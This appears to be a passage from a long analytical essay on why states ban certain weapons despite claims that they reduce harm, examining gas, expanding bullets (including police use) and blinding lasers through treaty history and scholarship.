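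This is unusually direct evidence about harm-reduction claims, but the cases involve different kinds of gas. Reed was describing one that disabled people briefly, while Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents, which killed and maimed so many people that hardly anyone would have believed they were humane. American officials were still calling tear gas humane in 1965, so the taboo may have deterred such claims only for gases where they were already implausible.

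Nuclear weapons are a better test, because some of them could be fairly small. Price and Tannenwald report that a few people proposed using very small, accurate nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because they could avoid killing civilians. The American government effectively ruled out nuclear weapons of any size. Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the decision suggests that leaders objected to all nuclear weapons, whatever their size. However, they also had powerful conventional weapons, so they gave up little by ruling out nuclear ones.

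Those conventional weapons included fuel-air explosives, which officers compared to a small nuclear explosion. Coalition forces also destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died as a result. Price and Tannenwald suggest that the nuclear taboo may have "permissive effects", making other destructive weapons look acceptable by comparison. Price later accepted in *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that the gas taboo has also helped make conventional weapons seem normal. Price still thinks the gas taboo is important, but doesn't think that dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. A taboo can therefore survive a harm-reduction claim without lowering total harm.

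### Rules made before anyone has been hurt

Stigma is harder to create for a weapon that nobody has used. Percy and Renic argue that campaigners rely on shock at what a weapon does to people, and that a new weapon has no victims to show. At the Hague conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because nobody had yet made one, so nobody could prove that they were inhumane. It was equally unproven that they were humane, but uncertainty alone gives a state that may want to use a weapon a reason to oppose a ban.

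Campaigners can respond by using an analogy to create the shock, as the ICRC did when it compared blinding lasers to the gas of the First World War. According to Percy and Renic, this grafting becomes easier over time because campaigners can cite each new treaty as a precedent. Its success still depends on the audience. Early unease about aerial bombing did not stop governments from using it when they were fighting colonial rebellions or believed their survival was at stake.

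Percy and Renic also think that an early rule can be valuable even if it fails. Governments broke or ignored the early rules on bombing, but later lawyers and diplomats could still build on them. Percy and Renic therefore want people to judge a rule by both its immediate effect and its contribution to later rules. This usefully corrects the view that every violated treaty is worthless, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a failed rule can always count as preparation for one not yet written. A fairer test would be whether states later restricted weapons that had failed early rules more often than similar weapons that had none. Even if the early rules on bombing eventually helped, they did not protect the people whom bombers killed in the meantime.

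### Broad and detailed treaties

An early treaty has to cover technology that its drafters could not foresee. Diplomats often try to prevent evasion by writing precise definitions, but *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) argues that precision can make a treaty fragile. Canfil distinguishes general words from vague ones. "Vehicle" is general because it covers a large category. An 1885 rule against vehicles in the park would have applied to the first cars, while a rule against horse-drawn carriages would not. "High" is vague because people disagree about where it begins. Canfil expects readers to agree on whether a general word covers a new technology, and to disagree when the word is vague.

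To test this, Canfil recruited 450 law students and practising lawyers for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They read an invented treaty that limited certain satellites and wrote advice on whether a new satellite counted towards the limit. Canfil randomly varied whether the treaty's definition was specific or broad and whether the satellite had a familiar or unprecedented kind of orbit. Some participants advised a neutral registration office, while others advised a government that badly wanted to launch the satellite.

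Participants usually read the specific treaty as restricting the familiar satellite but not the unprecedented one. The estimated effect of the new orbit was almost five points on a seven-point scale. They tended to read the broad treaty as restricting both. Working for the eager government made no statistically significant difference to participants' conclusions, though those who did wrote more about the government's credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text. The experiment shows how lawyers read a treaty when they want to sound persuasive, which may differ from what a government does with their advice.

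Canfil's historical example directly tests a harm-reduction claim. The Geneva Protocol, which has fewer than 350 words, condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and does not mention lethality. After news broke in 1965 that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new tear gases, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called them more humane than ordinary weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects soon passed. However, one of the new gases killed at least 1 to 2 percent of people exposed to it.

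The United States had never ratified the Protocol but now wanted to, hoping to influence talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. A 1969 government review concluded that most opinion probably favoured reading the Protocol to include tear gas. Among US allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American reading, which excluded it. In 1975, before the United States joined, President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war.

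Canfil credits the treaty's broad wording, and the officials' worries about looking like lawbreakers support that explanation. But the victory looks smaller given that American combat troops had left Vietnam by 1975, so the United States gave up less than it would have a few years earlier. Ford's order also allowed defensive uses that save lives, such as rescuing the crew of a crashed aircraft. The United States thus accepted the rule despite the claim that tear gas spares people, but kept an exemption based on that claim.

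Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which runs to about 200 pages and lists particular chemicals. The lists did not include novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents, when Russian agents used one to poison the defector Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, and states took until 2020 to update them. But the lists mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. The convention also has a general definition of chemical weapons, which covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for a forbidden purpose, listed or not. Canfil therefore goes too far in treating the omission as a loophole that kept states from alleging a violation. The case still supports Canfil's view of wording, since the general definition covered novichok and the detailed lists did not.

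### What the evidence cannot settle

All of these theories rest on a small number of weapons. Watts discusses about thirteen weapons or families of weapons and proposes six traits. Even if each trait were simply present or absent, the six could combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. Watts also derived the traits from the same history they are supposed to explain, and they have not yet been tested on new cases.

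Research on norms may also overrepresent successes, because failed campaigns often leave far fewer records than bans, which leave treaties and archives. Finding energetic campaigners behind every successful norm is weak evidence that they caused the success unless failed norms lacked such campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one failure, the temperance movement. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also ran a powerful campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that scholars cannot yet explain why tipping happens or predict when it will.

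The hardest problem is telling whether states avoid a weapon because of a norm or because they have little interest in it. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to be worth keeping. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies judged them useful on many occasions, and that historians tend to conclude that a weapon was useless if nobody used it. They add that a taboo can make a weapon seem useless by discouraging armies from training with it. That is plausible, but if a taboo could explain every low estimate of a weapon's value, no such estimate can count against the theory. The best evidence would come from comparing what military planners wrote about a weapon before a stigma formed with what their government later gave up.

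With that caution, these accounts suggest six conditions that later cases can test:

- States accept a ban more readily when the weapon has low military value. If the heaviest users of a valuable weapon gave it up and kept their word, this would be wrong or at least incomplete.
- They also accept it more readily when a substitute is available. If the substitute is as gentle as the forbidden weapon, the harm-reduction claim loses most of its force.
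- A ban lasts longer when it draws a line that is easy to see, such as "no gas", than when soldiers have to judge how much suffering is too much.
- A categorical objection withstands better performance. If support for a ban falls sharply once people believe that the technology makes fewer mistakes, the objection was mostly contingent.
- An early date helps, because armies have not yet bought the weapon or trained with it. The main evidence against this is that most bans came only after people had seen what a weapon did.
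- Exemptions do not swallow the rule. A ban can survive an exception for police or rescue missions if the exception stays within that setting, but not if armies can describe most of what they do as policing or rescue.

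## Expanding bullets, banned in war and used by police

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned bullets that expand in the human body, and people have argued ever since that such bullets can save lives. Armies have mostly kept to the ban, while many police forces use the bullets, partly to protect bystanders. With more than a century of practice to examine, we can compare explanations of why the rule has lasted, such as the bullets' low military value and revulsion at the wounds they cause.

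### What the bullet does to a body

An ordinary military rifle bullet has a lead core inside a complete jacket of harder metal. It tends to keep its shape and may leave the body fast enough to hit someone else. An expanding bullet has a hollow tip or soft lead exposed at the tip, so it spreads into a mushroom shape when it hits flesh. The wider bullet slows faster, makes a larger wound and is more likely to stop inside the body.

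Longuet (2016), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, explains the difference in terms of energy. A bullet of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

but only the part that it gives up inside the body does damage there. The slowing bullet throws the surrounding tissue outwards, opening a cavity that shrinks again within milliseconds but leaves badly damaged flesh. A bullet that stops in the body gives up all its energy and has none left to injure anyone behind. An expanding bullet is therefore safer for the bystander and worse for the person shot for the same reason.

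The table uses Longuet's figures to roughly compare two British army rifle bullets of the 1890s with a modern police pistol bullet. It assumes that both rifle bullets left the barrel with the same energy, that no bullet lost energy in flight, and that the pistol bullet stopped in the body.

| Bullet | Energy on leaving the barrel | Share given up in the body | Energy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| British .303 rifle, fully jacketed | 3,136 joules | 20% | About 630 joules |
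| British .303 rifle, expanding | 3,136 joules | 80% | About 2,510 joules |
| 9 mm police pistol, expanding | 490 joules | Up to 100% | Up to 490 joules |

The ICRC's surgical records suggest that bullets are much deadlier when they transfer more energy to the body. Among people with abdominal wounds who reached competent surgeons only after a few hours, fewer than 20 percent died if the bullet had transferred less than 1,100 joules, compared with 60 percent at 1,400 joules and 80 percent at 1,500. The expanding rifle bullet is far above the level at which deaths rise steeply, and the police bullet is well below it. The police bullet does less damage only because a pistol is much weaker than a rifle, and it still wounds worse than a jacketed bullet from the same pistol.

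### From exploding bullets to Dum Dum

The ban of 1899 built on an older one. In 1863 Russia introduced a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, such as an ammunition wagon, and by 1867 it had a version that also exploded in soft flesh. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes how Tsar Alexander II, reportedly worried about the welfare of troops, then called for an international rule. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned projectiles under 400 grammes that exploded or carried inflammable substances. The weight limit was an arbitrary line between rifle bullets and artillery shells. A shell can disable several men, but a rifle bullet usually hits only one. The reasoning was that an ordinary bullet would already have put him out of the fight, so the explosion only added suffering.

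Nineteen states joined, but they promised restraint only "in case of war among themselves", according to the text Finabel quotes. Trobec cites the historian Scott Keefer, who concludes that the rule operated "without regard to the mass of humanity outside its protection". European armies could still fire exploding bullets at most of the people they fought in Africa and Asia.

Diplomats could hardly have banned expanding bullets in the same year, because nearly every army used soft lead bullets, which often flattened on impact. At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed extending the St Petersburg rule to these bullets because they caused similar wounds. The proposal failed because most continental armies would have had to replace their ammunition at great expense. Armies later changed their bullets for an unrelated reason. The new smokeless powder drove bullets so fast that they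 needed a metal jacket, and jacketed bullets generally kept their shape in the body. Trobec argues that only this change made a ban possible.

Britain adopted a jacketed .303 bullet too, but its soldiers in India complained that men hit by it kept charging. From 1895 the ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, cut back the jacket to expose the lead at the tip. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) records that the British used such bullets on India's north-western frontier and in Sudan in 1898, and that the factory at Woolwich made further versions. All of these bullets became known as "dum-dums".

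In Germany, the surgeon Paul von Bruns fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the results. Another surgeon, Friedrich von Esmarch, then appealed to the Hague delegates to ban them. Von Esmarch thought the bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" but not in a European war. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston objected that von Bruns had tested soft-nosed bullets made in Germany for Mauser rifles, not British bullets.

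### Ardagh's argument in 1899

Tsar Nicholas II had called the Hague conference to limit armaments, and the Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets, which were not on his programme. Major General Sir John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, defended the bullets. He said a "civilized" soldier hit by a small bullet would lie down and wait for a stretcher, but a "fanatical barbarian" would run on with spear or sword and "may have cut off your head" before anyone could explain the rules to him.

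The Russian delegate Arthur Raffalovich answered that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael, whose country also had a colonial army, said that small-calibre rifles with ordinary bullets were enough to stop an attack. His reply was probably more damaging, because Ardagh's argument depended on a military need for expanding bullets.

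British defenders also claimed that the bullet did less harm than the alternatives. According to the Small Arms Defense Journal, they pointed out that one expanding version, the Mark III, wounded much less severely than the large lead bullets that British rifles had fired before the .303. The army doctor J. B. Hamilton and the surgeon Arthur Barker called expanding bullets more merciful because each could injure only one man, while a jacketed bullet might pass through two or three and badly wound a fourth. Police forces now make essentially the same argument, but about passers-by rather than other soldiers in the line of fire. Ardagh also argued before the conference that deadlier firearms had made wars shorter and less bloody.

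The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, wanted the rule instead to ban any bullet that caused needlessly cruel wounds, whatever its design. He complained that nobody had proved the dum-dum caused such wounds. He also argued that someone might invent a bullet that expanded evenly without wounding cruelly, and the proposed text would still forbid it. Other delegates replied that a general principle would be easier to evade, because states would disagree about which injuries were excessive.

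On 21 July 1899 the conference adopted the declaration by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. The parties agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core or has cuts in it. Like the St Petersburg rule, the declaration bound the parties only in wars with each other. It ceased to apply if a state outside the agreement joined the war.

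The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets* records that Portugal joined on 29 August 1907 and Britain the next day. The United States has never joined.

### Humanity or rivalry?

Much evidence suggests that rivalry with Britain also influenced the vote, although supporters presented the ban as a humanitarian measure and many lawyers still describe it that way. Hardly any other army used the bullets in combat, so most delegations could condemn them without giving anything up. Russia wanted to slow the introduction of new weapons because it could barely afford to match the quick-firing artillery that Germany and Austria-Hungary had just bought. Chas describes the dum-dum as a symbol of British power and quotes other historians who see the declaration as the result of a "media spectacle".

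The press covered the conference heavily. *Peace conferences and the century of total war* (Best, 1999) describes how the British journalist W. T. Stead stayed in The Hague throughout, interviewed celebrities and started a penny weekly called *War against War*. When the Boer War began soon after the conference, continental editors and cartoonists mocked Britain relentlessly. Hansard records that the MP John Dillon asked in June 1899 whether Ardagh had been authorised to defend the bullet and whether only two delegations had sided with him. American critics thought the outrage was selective. A September 1899 editorial, reprinted in the Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013), called the delegates hypocrites and cited an English writer's claim that Russia's newest rifle bullet was crueller than the dum-dum.

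Ardagh's motives were also mixed. If Britain had wanted the bullets only for colonial wars, it could have signed the declaration, which did not protect people whose rulers were not party to it. Ardagh later acknowledged this, writing that he would have accepted the restriction had he not doubted that Britain's ordinary bullet was good enough even for "civilized" war. Britain's public argument was about India and Sudan, but its army also wanted to keep the bullet for use in Europe.

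The humanitarian concern may still have been sincere. Rivalry helps explain why delegates condemned a British bullet and not, for example, the explosive shells that all their countries owned. It explains less well why Britain went back to the older jacketed bullet for the Boer War, when no treaty stopped it from using expanding ones. The *Daily Mail* praised the decision and, Chas reports, almost no newspaper defended the dum-dum. Whether ministers were revolted by the wounds or only afraid of what others would say, they kept the bullet out of a major war because of an expectation they had formally rejected. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the Boers were of European descent, and Ardagh had claimed the bullet was needed mainly against people who were not.

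By 1907 Britain had abandoned its plans to use expanding bullets in combat, and a new Liberal government wanted to be seen as a supporter of arms control. But its military delegates recommended signing only if every state accepted the ban, because they feared an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" when theirs did not. By joining, Britain gave up the option of using a bullet that its officers evidently still thought useful, though it gained a promise that other parties would not use such bullets against it.

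### Why police officers carry them

Longuet finds two practical reasons in the literature for police to use expanding bullets. They protect bystanders, and they are more likely to stop an armed suspect at once, before he can fire back. Police in New York, France and Switzerland have used them, even though Switzerland helped to put the ban on the agenda in 1899. Longuet's press references include a controversy in 2001 over Swiss police plans to use the bullets, criticism from Amnesty International in 2006 and official approval in 2010.

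The physics of over-penetration is well understood, but its effect on total harm is harder to establish. Longuet relies on legal and ballistic studies for the benefit to bystanders but does not count how many people the change of ammunition has spared. Suppose, for illustration, that a jacketed pistol bullet kills 30 percent of the people it hits and an expanding one kills 35 percent. If all lives count equally and nothing else changes, the expanding bullet saves lives overall only if more than one jacketed bullet in twenty would also kill a bystander. Few shootings take place in such crowded conditions. The police case therefore seems to depend heavily on the other reason, that stopping an attacker sooner saves the people he is attacking. It may also depend on giving less weight to the attacker's life than to theirs.

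Critics find it absurd that a government may fire bullets at its own citizens that it may not fire at an enemy army. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war". American officials have turned the comparison around, arguing that a bullet fit for police use cannot be inherently inhumane. (They have made the same argument for tear gas.)

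Longuet defends the double standard in two ways. The simpler defence is that a pistol bullet, with about 500 joules of energy, cannot make the same wound as the rifle bullet the delegates of 1899 had in mind, which had about 3,000. Longuet considers this the most convincing argument, and it works well for ordinary patrol officers, but it does not cover police who use rifles. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper used an expanding bullet in a military rifle to kill a man who had seriously wounded an officer and barricaded himself in his apartment.

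The other defence is that police may shoot in far fewer situations. United Nations principles allow officers to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, whereas a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier who isn't threatening anyone, unless the enemy has surrendered or is already out of the fight. When an officer may lawfully shoot to kill, the suspect's death may be necessary to save someone else. In war, many of those shot would have survived an ordinary bullet, and the army had no need to kill them once they were disabled. Police law also restricts how often officers may shoot, which limits the total extra harm a more damaging bullet can do. The law of war has no comparable limit on how many enemy soldiers an army may shoot.

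This is a good reason for different rules in most cases, but it is weaker when soldiers fight in a city. A family in the next room benefits from a bullet that stops in a gunman's body, whether a soldier or a police officer fired it. Some lawyers think protecting civilians could justify wounding combatants more severely. Longuet replies that the International Court of Justice has called both the protection of civilians and the rule against unnecessary suffering "cardinal" principles, without ranking them. This answers the claim that the law already gives civilians priority, but it does not address the moral argument that the law should do so.

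Longuet would let soldiers use expanding bullets in planned hostage rescues if they follow police rules on when to shoot. Longuet would not issue the bullets to troops who both fight and police, because each soldier would need two kinds of ammunition and have to choose between them under fire. An exception for planned rescues can stay small because commanders know the operation's purpose in advance, but an exception for protecting civilians in general could cover much of modern warfare.

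### The American position

The United States voted against the declaration and did not join it, but for most of the following century its soldiers used jacketed bullets like everyone else's. Army training material has described the ban as customary law that the United States follows in practice. *Warfare is deadly bullets oughta be too* (2011), a column on the website Military.com, complained that combat units still followed the 1899 rule. The complaint is useful evidence because an opponent of the rule had no reason to exaggerate how well American forces kept it.

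Chas cites reports that American troops found their standard M855 rifle bullet ineffective at close range in cities, much as British soldiers had complained about the .303 in India. One writer has imagined soldiers needing expanding bullets to stop suicide bombers. Defenders of expanding bullets, then and now, tend to concede that the wounds are terrible but argue that they are necessary.

A Defense Department review concluded in 2013 that the declaration did not reflect customary law. The department's *Law of War Manual*, issued in 2015, made this position public. It holds that the law of war bans expanding bullets only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". This is close to what Crozier proposed in 1899, and the *Manual* cites his objections. An article in Just Security reported that the department had not previously taken an official position on using such bullets in combat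 outside counterterrorism operations. American forces had already used them in counterterrorism and hostage rescue, sometimes during armed conflicts. In 2015 the Army also began a competition for a new pistol able to fire expanding ammunition.

The policy has not visibly changed since. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes the manual's third revision, which dealt with how commanders should decide whether a person is a civilian. Chas (2026) still treats the 2015 position on bullets as the American one. The clearest change in equipment so far is in pistols, which have little influence on battles. A standard infantry rifle bullet designed to expand would challenge the norm much more seriously.

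### The rule in current law

Most international lawyers think the ban now binds every state, including those that never joined the declaration. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, conclude from state practice that the ban is customary law in both international and civil wars. The United States disputes this. Longuet agrees with it that some expanding bullets, especially those from pistols, may not cause needless injury, but thinks this does not allow a state to deny that the customary ban exists.

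The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in an international conflict, in almost the same words as the 1899 ban. In 2010 the member states extended the crime to civil wars. This made the line between war and policing more important, because a government fighting rebels may also be making arrests and freeing hostages in the same towns. American officials say the crime covers only expanding bullets that are also calculated to cause superfluous injury.

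Governments can evidently support the same ban without agreeing on what is wrong with the weapon. Britain, Australia and Canada all condemn expanding bullets in their military manuals, but the British and Australian manuals refer to unnecessary suffering, while Canada's, as Chas reports, calls the bullets indiscriminate in their effect. The Canadian reason is hard to reconcile with the physics, since an expanding bullet is less likely than a jacketed one to injure someone it was not aimed at.

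Recent scholarship complicates the humanitarian account without rejecting it. Chas argues that ethical and national interests jointly influenced the ban, and cites the historian Maartje Abbenhuis's 2025 work on the dum-dum controversy in British politics. Trobec pays more attention to technology and asks what armies could do without at each date. This approach gives better evidence of why the rule lasted, because it allows comparisons between similar bullets at different times.

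### What kept the rule alive

The failure of Sweden's 1874 proposal is strong evidence that the prospects for a ban depended partly on how much armies had to give up. Soft lead bullets already caused wounds like those that shocked Europe in the 1890s, and the St Petersburg Declaration had already condemned needless suffering. By 1899, however, most armies had jacketed bullets and no longer needed soft lead ones. The public campaign of the 1890s was also much larger, so the change in bullets cannot be the whole explanation. But the campaign probably would not have succeeded if every army had still been firing soft lead.

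A clear definition helped too. An inspector can cut open a bullet and see whether the jacket covers the tip, and an army has to choose compliant bullets only once, when it orders ammunition. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of allegations that armies had broken the rule but of no proven case. They also point out that a rule about how a bullet is built can miss its purpose, because a fully jacketed bullet may turn over inside the body and make a wound like an expanding bullet's, yet the wording does not clearly forbid such bullets.

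Switzerland later proposed an effects-based test that would have banned bullets that, when fired from 25 metres or more, released over 20 joules per centimetre in the first 15 centimetres of the wound, or 300 joules in total. The test would cover jacketed bullets that tumble, but it might not have given armies the freedom that Crozier wanted. A police pistol bullet that released most of its 490 joules over that distance would also exceed the limit. The test would also require laboratories and agreed methods, while the 1899 definition can be applied by looking at the bullet.

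The St Petersburg ban weakened despite its clear 400-gramme limit. Once armies had to fight aircraft and light armoured vehicles, they wanted small explosive projectiles, and they also adopted 40 mm grenades for use against people. Trobec describes how these weapons spread with little protest, and how lawyers came to read the ban as covering mainly bullets designed to explode inside a person. The principle against needless suffering survived, but the rule now covers much less than its text does. The bans on exploding projectiles and expanding bullets came from the same concern about wounds, but the first shrank because armies found new uses for the weapons it covered, and they found no comparable new need for expanding rifle bullets.

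Habit probably explains some of the American restraint, since the United States kept to jacketed bullets without having promised to. But in the *Manual*, American officials attribute the general lack of use to technical and military problems, including the risk that weapons will malfunction, and deny that it shows moral disapproval. They have an interest in saying so, because a practice becomes binding custom only if states follow it out of a sense of obligation. Still, their explanation fits the long non-use of these bullets in war about as well as a strong norm does.

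Revulsion seems to have mattered most at the beginning. It helped put expanding bullets on the agenda and probably influenced Britain during the Boer War. It did not stop police forces from adopting the bullets once they had a strong reason to. Anyone who objected to expansion itself would also object to it in a police pistol. Some people do, but most governments have decided that the setting makes a difference. The objection therefore depends mostly on who is shooting, with what gun and for what purpose.

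The ban probably lasted because armies gave up little by keeping it and because the definition made cheating easy to recognise. The claim that expanding bullets spare people did not overturn the ban, but armies rarely had much to gain from accepting it. Fighting in crowded cities could change this, because bullets that pass through walls and bodies are a greater problem there for an army that wants to avoid killing civilians. One case is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed, since the substitute, the clear definition and the public disgust were all present in 1899. It does show that a ban can last for more than a century while its opponents keep arguing, with some reason, that the forbidden weapon is safer for bystanders.

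## Blinding lasers, banned before they were widely used

States banned blinding lasers in 1995, when armies had little more than prototypes. By contrast, British soldiers had been firing expanding bullets at people for several years when delegates banned those bullets in 1899. American military lawyers had argued that blinding lasers were more humane than bullets and shells. The laser ban suggests that claiming a weapon reduces harm can fail to prevent a ban even when the weapon has few known victims. But states may have found the claim easy to reject because hardly any of them wanted the weapon.

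### How a laser injures the eye

A laser too weak to burn skin can still destroy sight, because the eye focuses the beam. In a 1988 memorandum that the ICRC reproduces among its case files, US Army lawyers explained that the eye concentrates light about 100,000 times onto the retina, the sensitive layer at the back. A strong beam burns the retina and makes it bleed into the eye. A weaker beam leaves a smaller burn, and one too weak to burn the retina only dazzles.

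The danger is greatest with visible and near-infrared light, which passes easily through the front of the eye. Peters (1996), who attended the treaty talks for Human Rights Watch, puts this range at roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres in *Blinding Laser Weapons* and adds that binoculars worsen the injury by gathering more light. Many ordinary military lasers work in the same range, so a laser weapon differs from a laser tool mostly in its purpose.

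| Device | Purpose of the beam | Danger to eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Rangefinder | Measures the distance to a target | Many models can blind by accident |
| Target designator | Marks a target for a guided bomb or missile | Can blind by accident |
| Anti-sensor laser | Overloads or burns out cameras and night sights | Can blind anyone looking through binoculars or a simple gunsight |
| Dazzler | Impairs sight for a time | Can burn the retina at short range |
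| Blinding weapon | Destroys sight | Permanent injury is the aim |

Accidents showed the danger early. McCall (1997) reports in *Blinded by the Light* that the American military had at least 23 major laser exposure accidents by 1984. The Army warned its M1 tank crews that the rangefinder was hazardous out to 8,000 metres.

A dazzler is hard to make safe because its effect depends on distance. Once a beam has spread well beyond its original width, and ignoring losses in the air, its intensity is

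I = 4P / (πθ²d²)

where P is the power of the laser, θ the angle at which the beam spreads (in radians) and d the distance. Intensity therefore falls with the square of the distance. A beam that is half a metre wide at one kilometre is only 10 centimetres wide at 200 metres, and 25 times as intense. A setting that dazzles a distant driver could burn the retina of somebody who steps into the beam nearby. One safeguard, described on the safety website page *Laser blinding weapons*, is to pair the dazzler with an eye-safe rangefinder.

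### From science fiction to a treaty conference

Sweden raised the danger of blinding lasers at expert conferences in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, according to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). Some participants thought nobody was likely to build such weapons soon. Peters records that two American companies received military contracts in 1975 and 1976 to develop them for attack helicopters.

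At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution suggesting that existing law forbade armies to blind people with lasers. A few states that were interested in the weapons opposed it. Doswald-Beck recalls that the proposal got little discussion because the vast majority of states knew nothing of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

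The ICRC then held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists, military officers and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. They examined whether the weapons would blind people and compared blindness with other war injuries. The last meeting included 37 government officials from 22 countries. Participants disagreed about whether the law already banned blinding, but the vast majority wanted a new rule.

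The outcry over landmines gave the campaign against blinding lasers its opportunity. It was the main reason France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Sweden pressed other governments until they left open the possibility of a new protocol. The European Parliament and the Organisation of African Unity later endorsed a ban on blinding lasers in resolutions that also dealt with mines.

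The ICRC also compared blinding lasers to poison gas. In September 1994 it published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The comparison was shrewd, because governments had banned gas even though some people had defended it as merciful.

In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco displayed a portable "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle. In September, Human Rights Watch reported that, by the Army's own account, the LCMS could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the weapon as a problem for the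 distant future.

Support for a ban began before the brochure and the display of weapons, so neither can fully explain it. In August 1994, before the ICRC published the brochure, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke at a preparatory meeting already favoured banning the use of lasers to blind. By January 1995, before Norinco's display, 25 countries supported a protocol. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, counts 37 by the time the laser committee first met in Vienna that autumn. The comparison with gas and the sight of weapons for sale may have widened support, but Sweden and the ICRC had won over the first dozen governments without them.

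### The American argument that blinding was lawful

In their 1988 memorandum, the Army lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind their enemies. They reasoned that because soldiers may kill one another, the law cannot require that a wounded enemy recover when the war ends. They also argued that a laser injury was "more humane" than injuries from bullets, mines and shell fragments, which had blinded soldiers in every recent American war and had often killed them.

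The lawyers also thought a ban would be inconsistent. A gunner could lawfully aim a laser at a tank to guide an attack, even if it might blind soldiers riding on the outside. They argued that it would be strange if the gunner could not also aim a laser at another soldier walking ten metres away. Drollette describes US Air Force research being defended on the similar ground that blinding people was no worse than burning them with napalm or blowing them up.

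But the right to kill an enemy does not make every way of wounding him lawful. The Army lawyers accepted the bans on poisoned weapons and some hollow-point bullets, which also apply to people whom soldiers may kill. Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that lasers do less harm than the usual alternative, which is often a wound rather than death. Peters notes that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and an estimated half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days.

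Suppose a laser permanently blinds 80 of every 100 soldiers it hits and kills none. An army that replaced its rifles with lasers would save about 25 lives per 100 casualties. It would also blind 80 people, whereas many of the 75 who survived a rifle wound would have recovered. Someone could still prefer the laser, but they would need a stronger argument than "blindness is better than death".

The tank example is harder to answer, because the injury is the same whether or not the gunner intends it. But the law of war already distinguishes harm that soldiers intend from harm they only foresee. An army may attack a military target knowing that some civilians nearby could die, but it may not aim at them. Doswald-Beck applies the same distinction to the blinding of soldiers. Protecting the eyes of people whom the enemy may shoot is unusual but not contradictory.

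American officials also undercut their own claim that it was better to blind than to kill by insisting that their lasers were meant for optical equipment and not for people. Human Rights Watch found this odd, because a laser meant only for equipment is not an alternative to shooting people.

### What changed the Pentagon's mind

In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate uses of lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton told members of Congress that talks on lasers would distract from the more urgent problem of landmines.

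On 31 August the Army awarded a contract for its first LCMS weapons, part of a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and promised to support negotiations on a ban. The Army planned to go ahead with the LCMS anyway, arguing that it was designed to disable optical equipment. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, Perry's deputy ordered the Army to stop. *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, describes how the Army gave in reluctantly, with a senior general still insisting that the programme complied with the law of war and Pentagon policy.

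Public exposure was part of the reason. In May, Human Rights Watch had described ten American laser programmes, several previously unknown to the public, and said the defense secretary's office did not seem to have an overview of them. According to Doswald-Beck, that report, the press coverage and the ICRC's lobbying prompted a high-level Pentagon study. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry asking for a change of policy.

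The Pentagon also had reason to fear other countries' lasers, and a ban that bound China as well as the United States could protect American soldiers from them. American forces relied heavily on optical equipment, and a Marine Corps document warned that enemy lasers could stop Marines from looking towards the enemy. In the 1980s American officials had condemned the Soviet Union's apparent interest in such weapons, without mentioning that their own lawyers saw nothing unlawful in them. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, its spokesman spoke of a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

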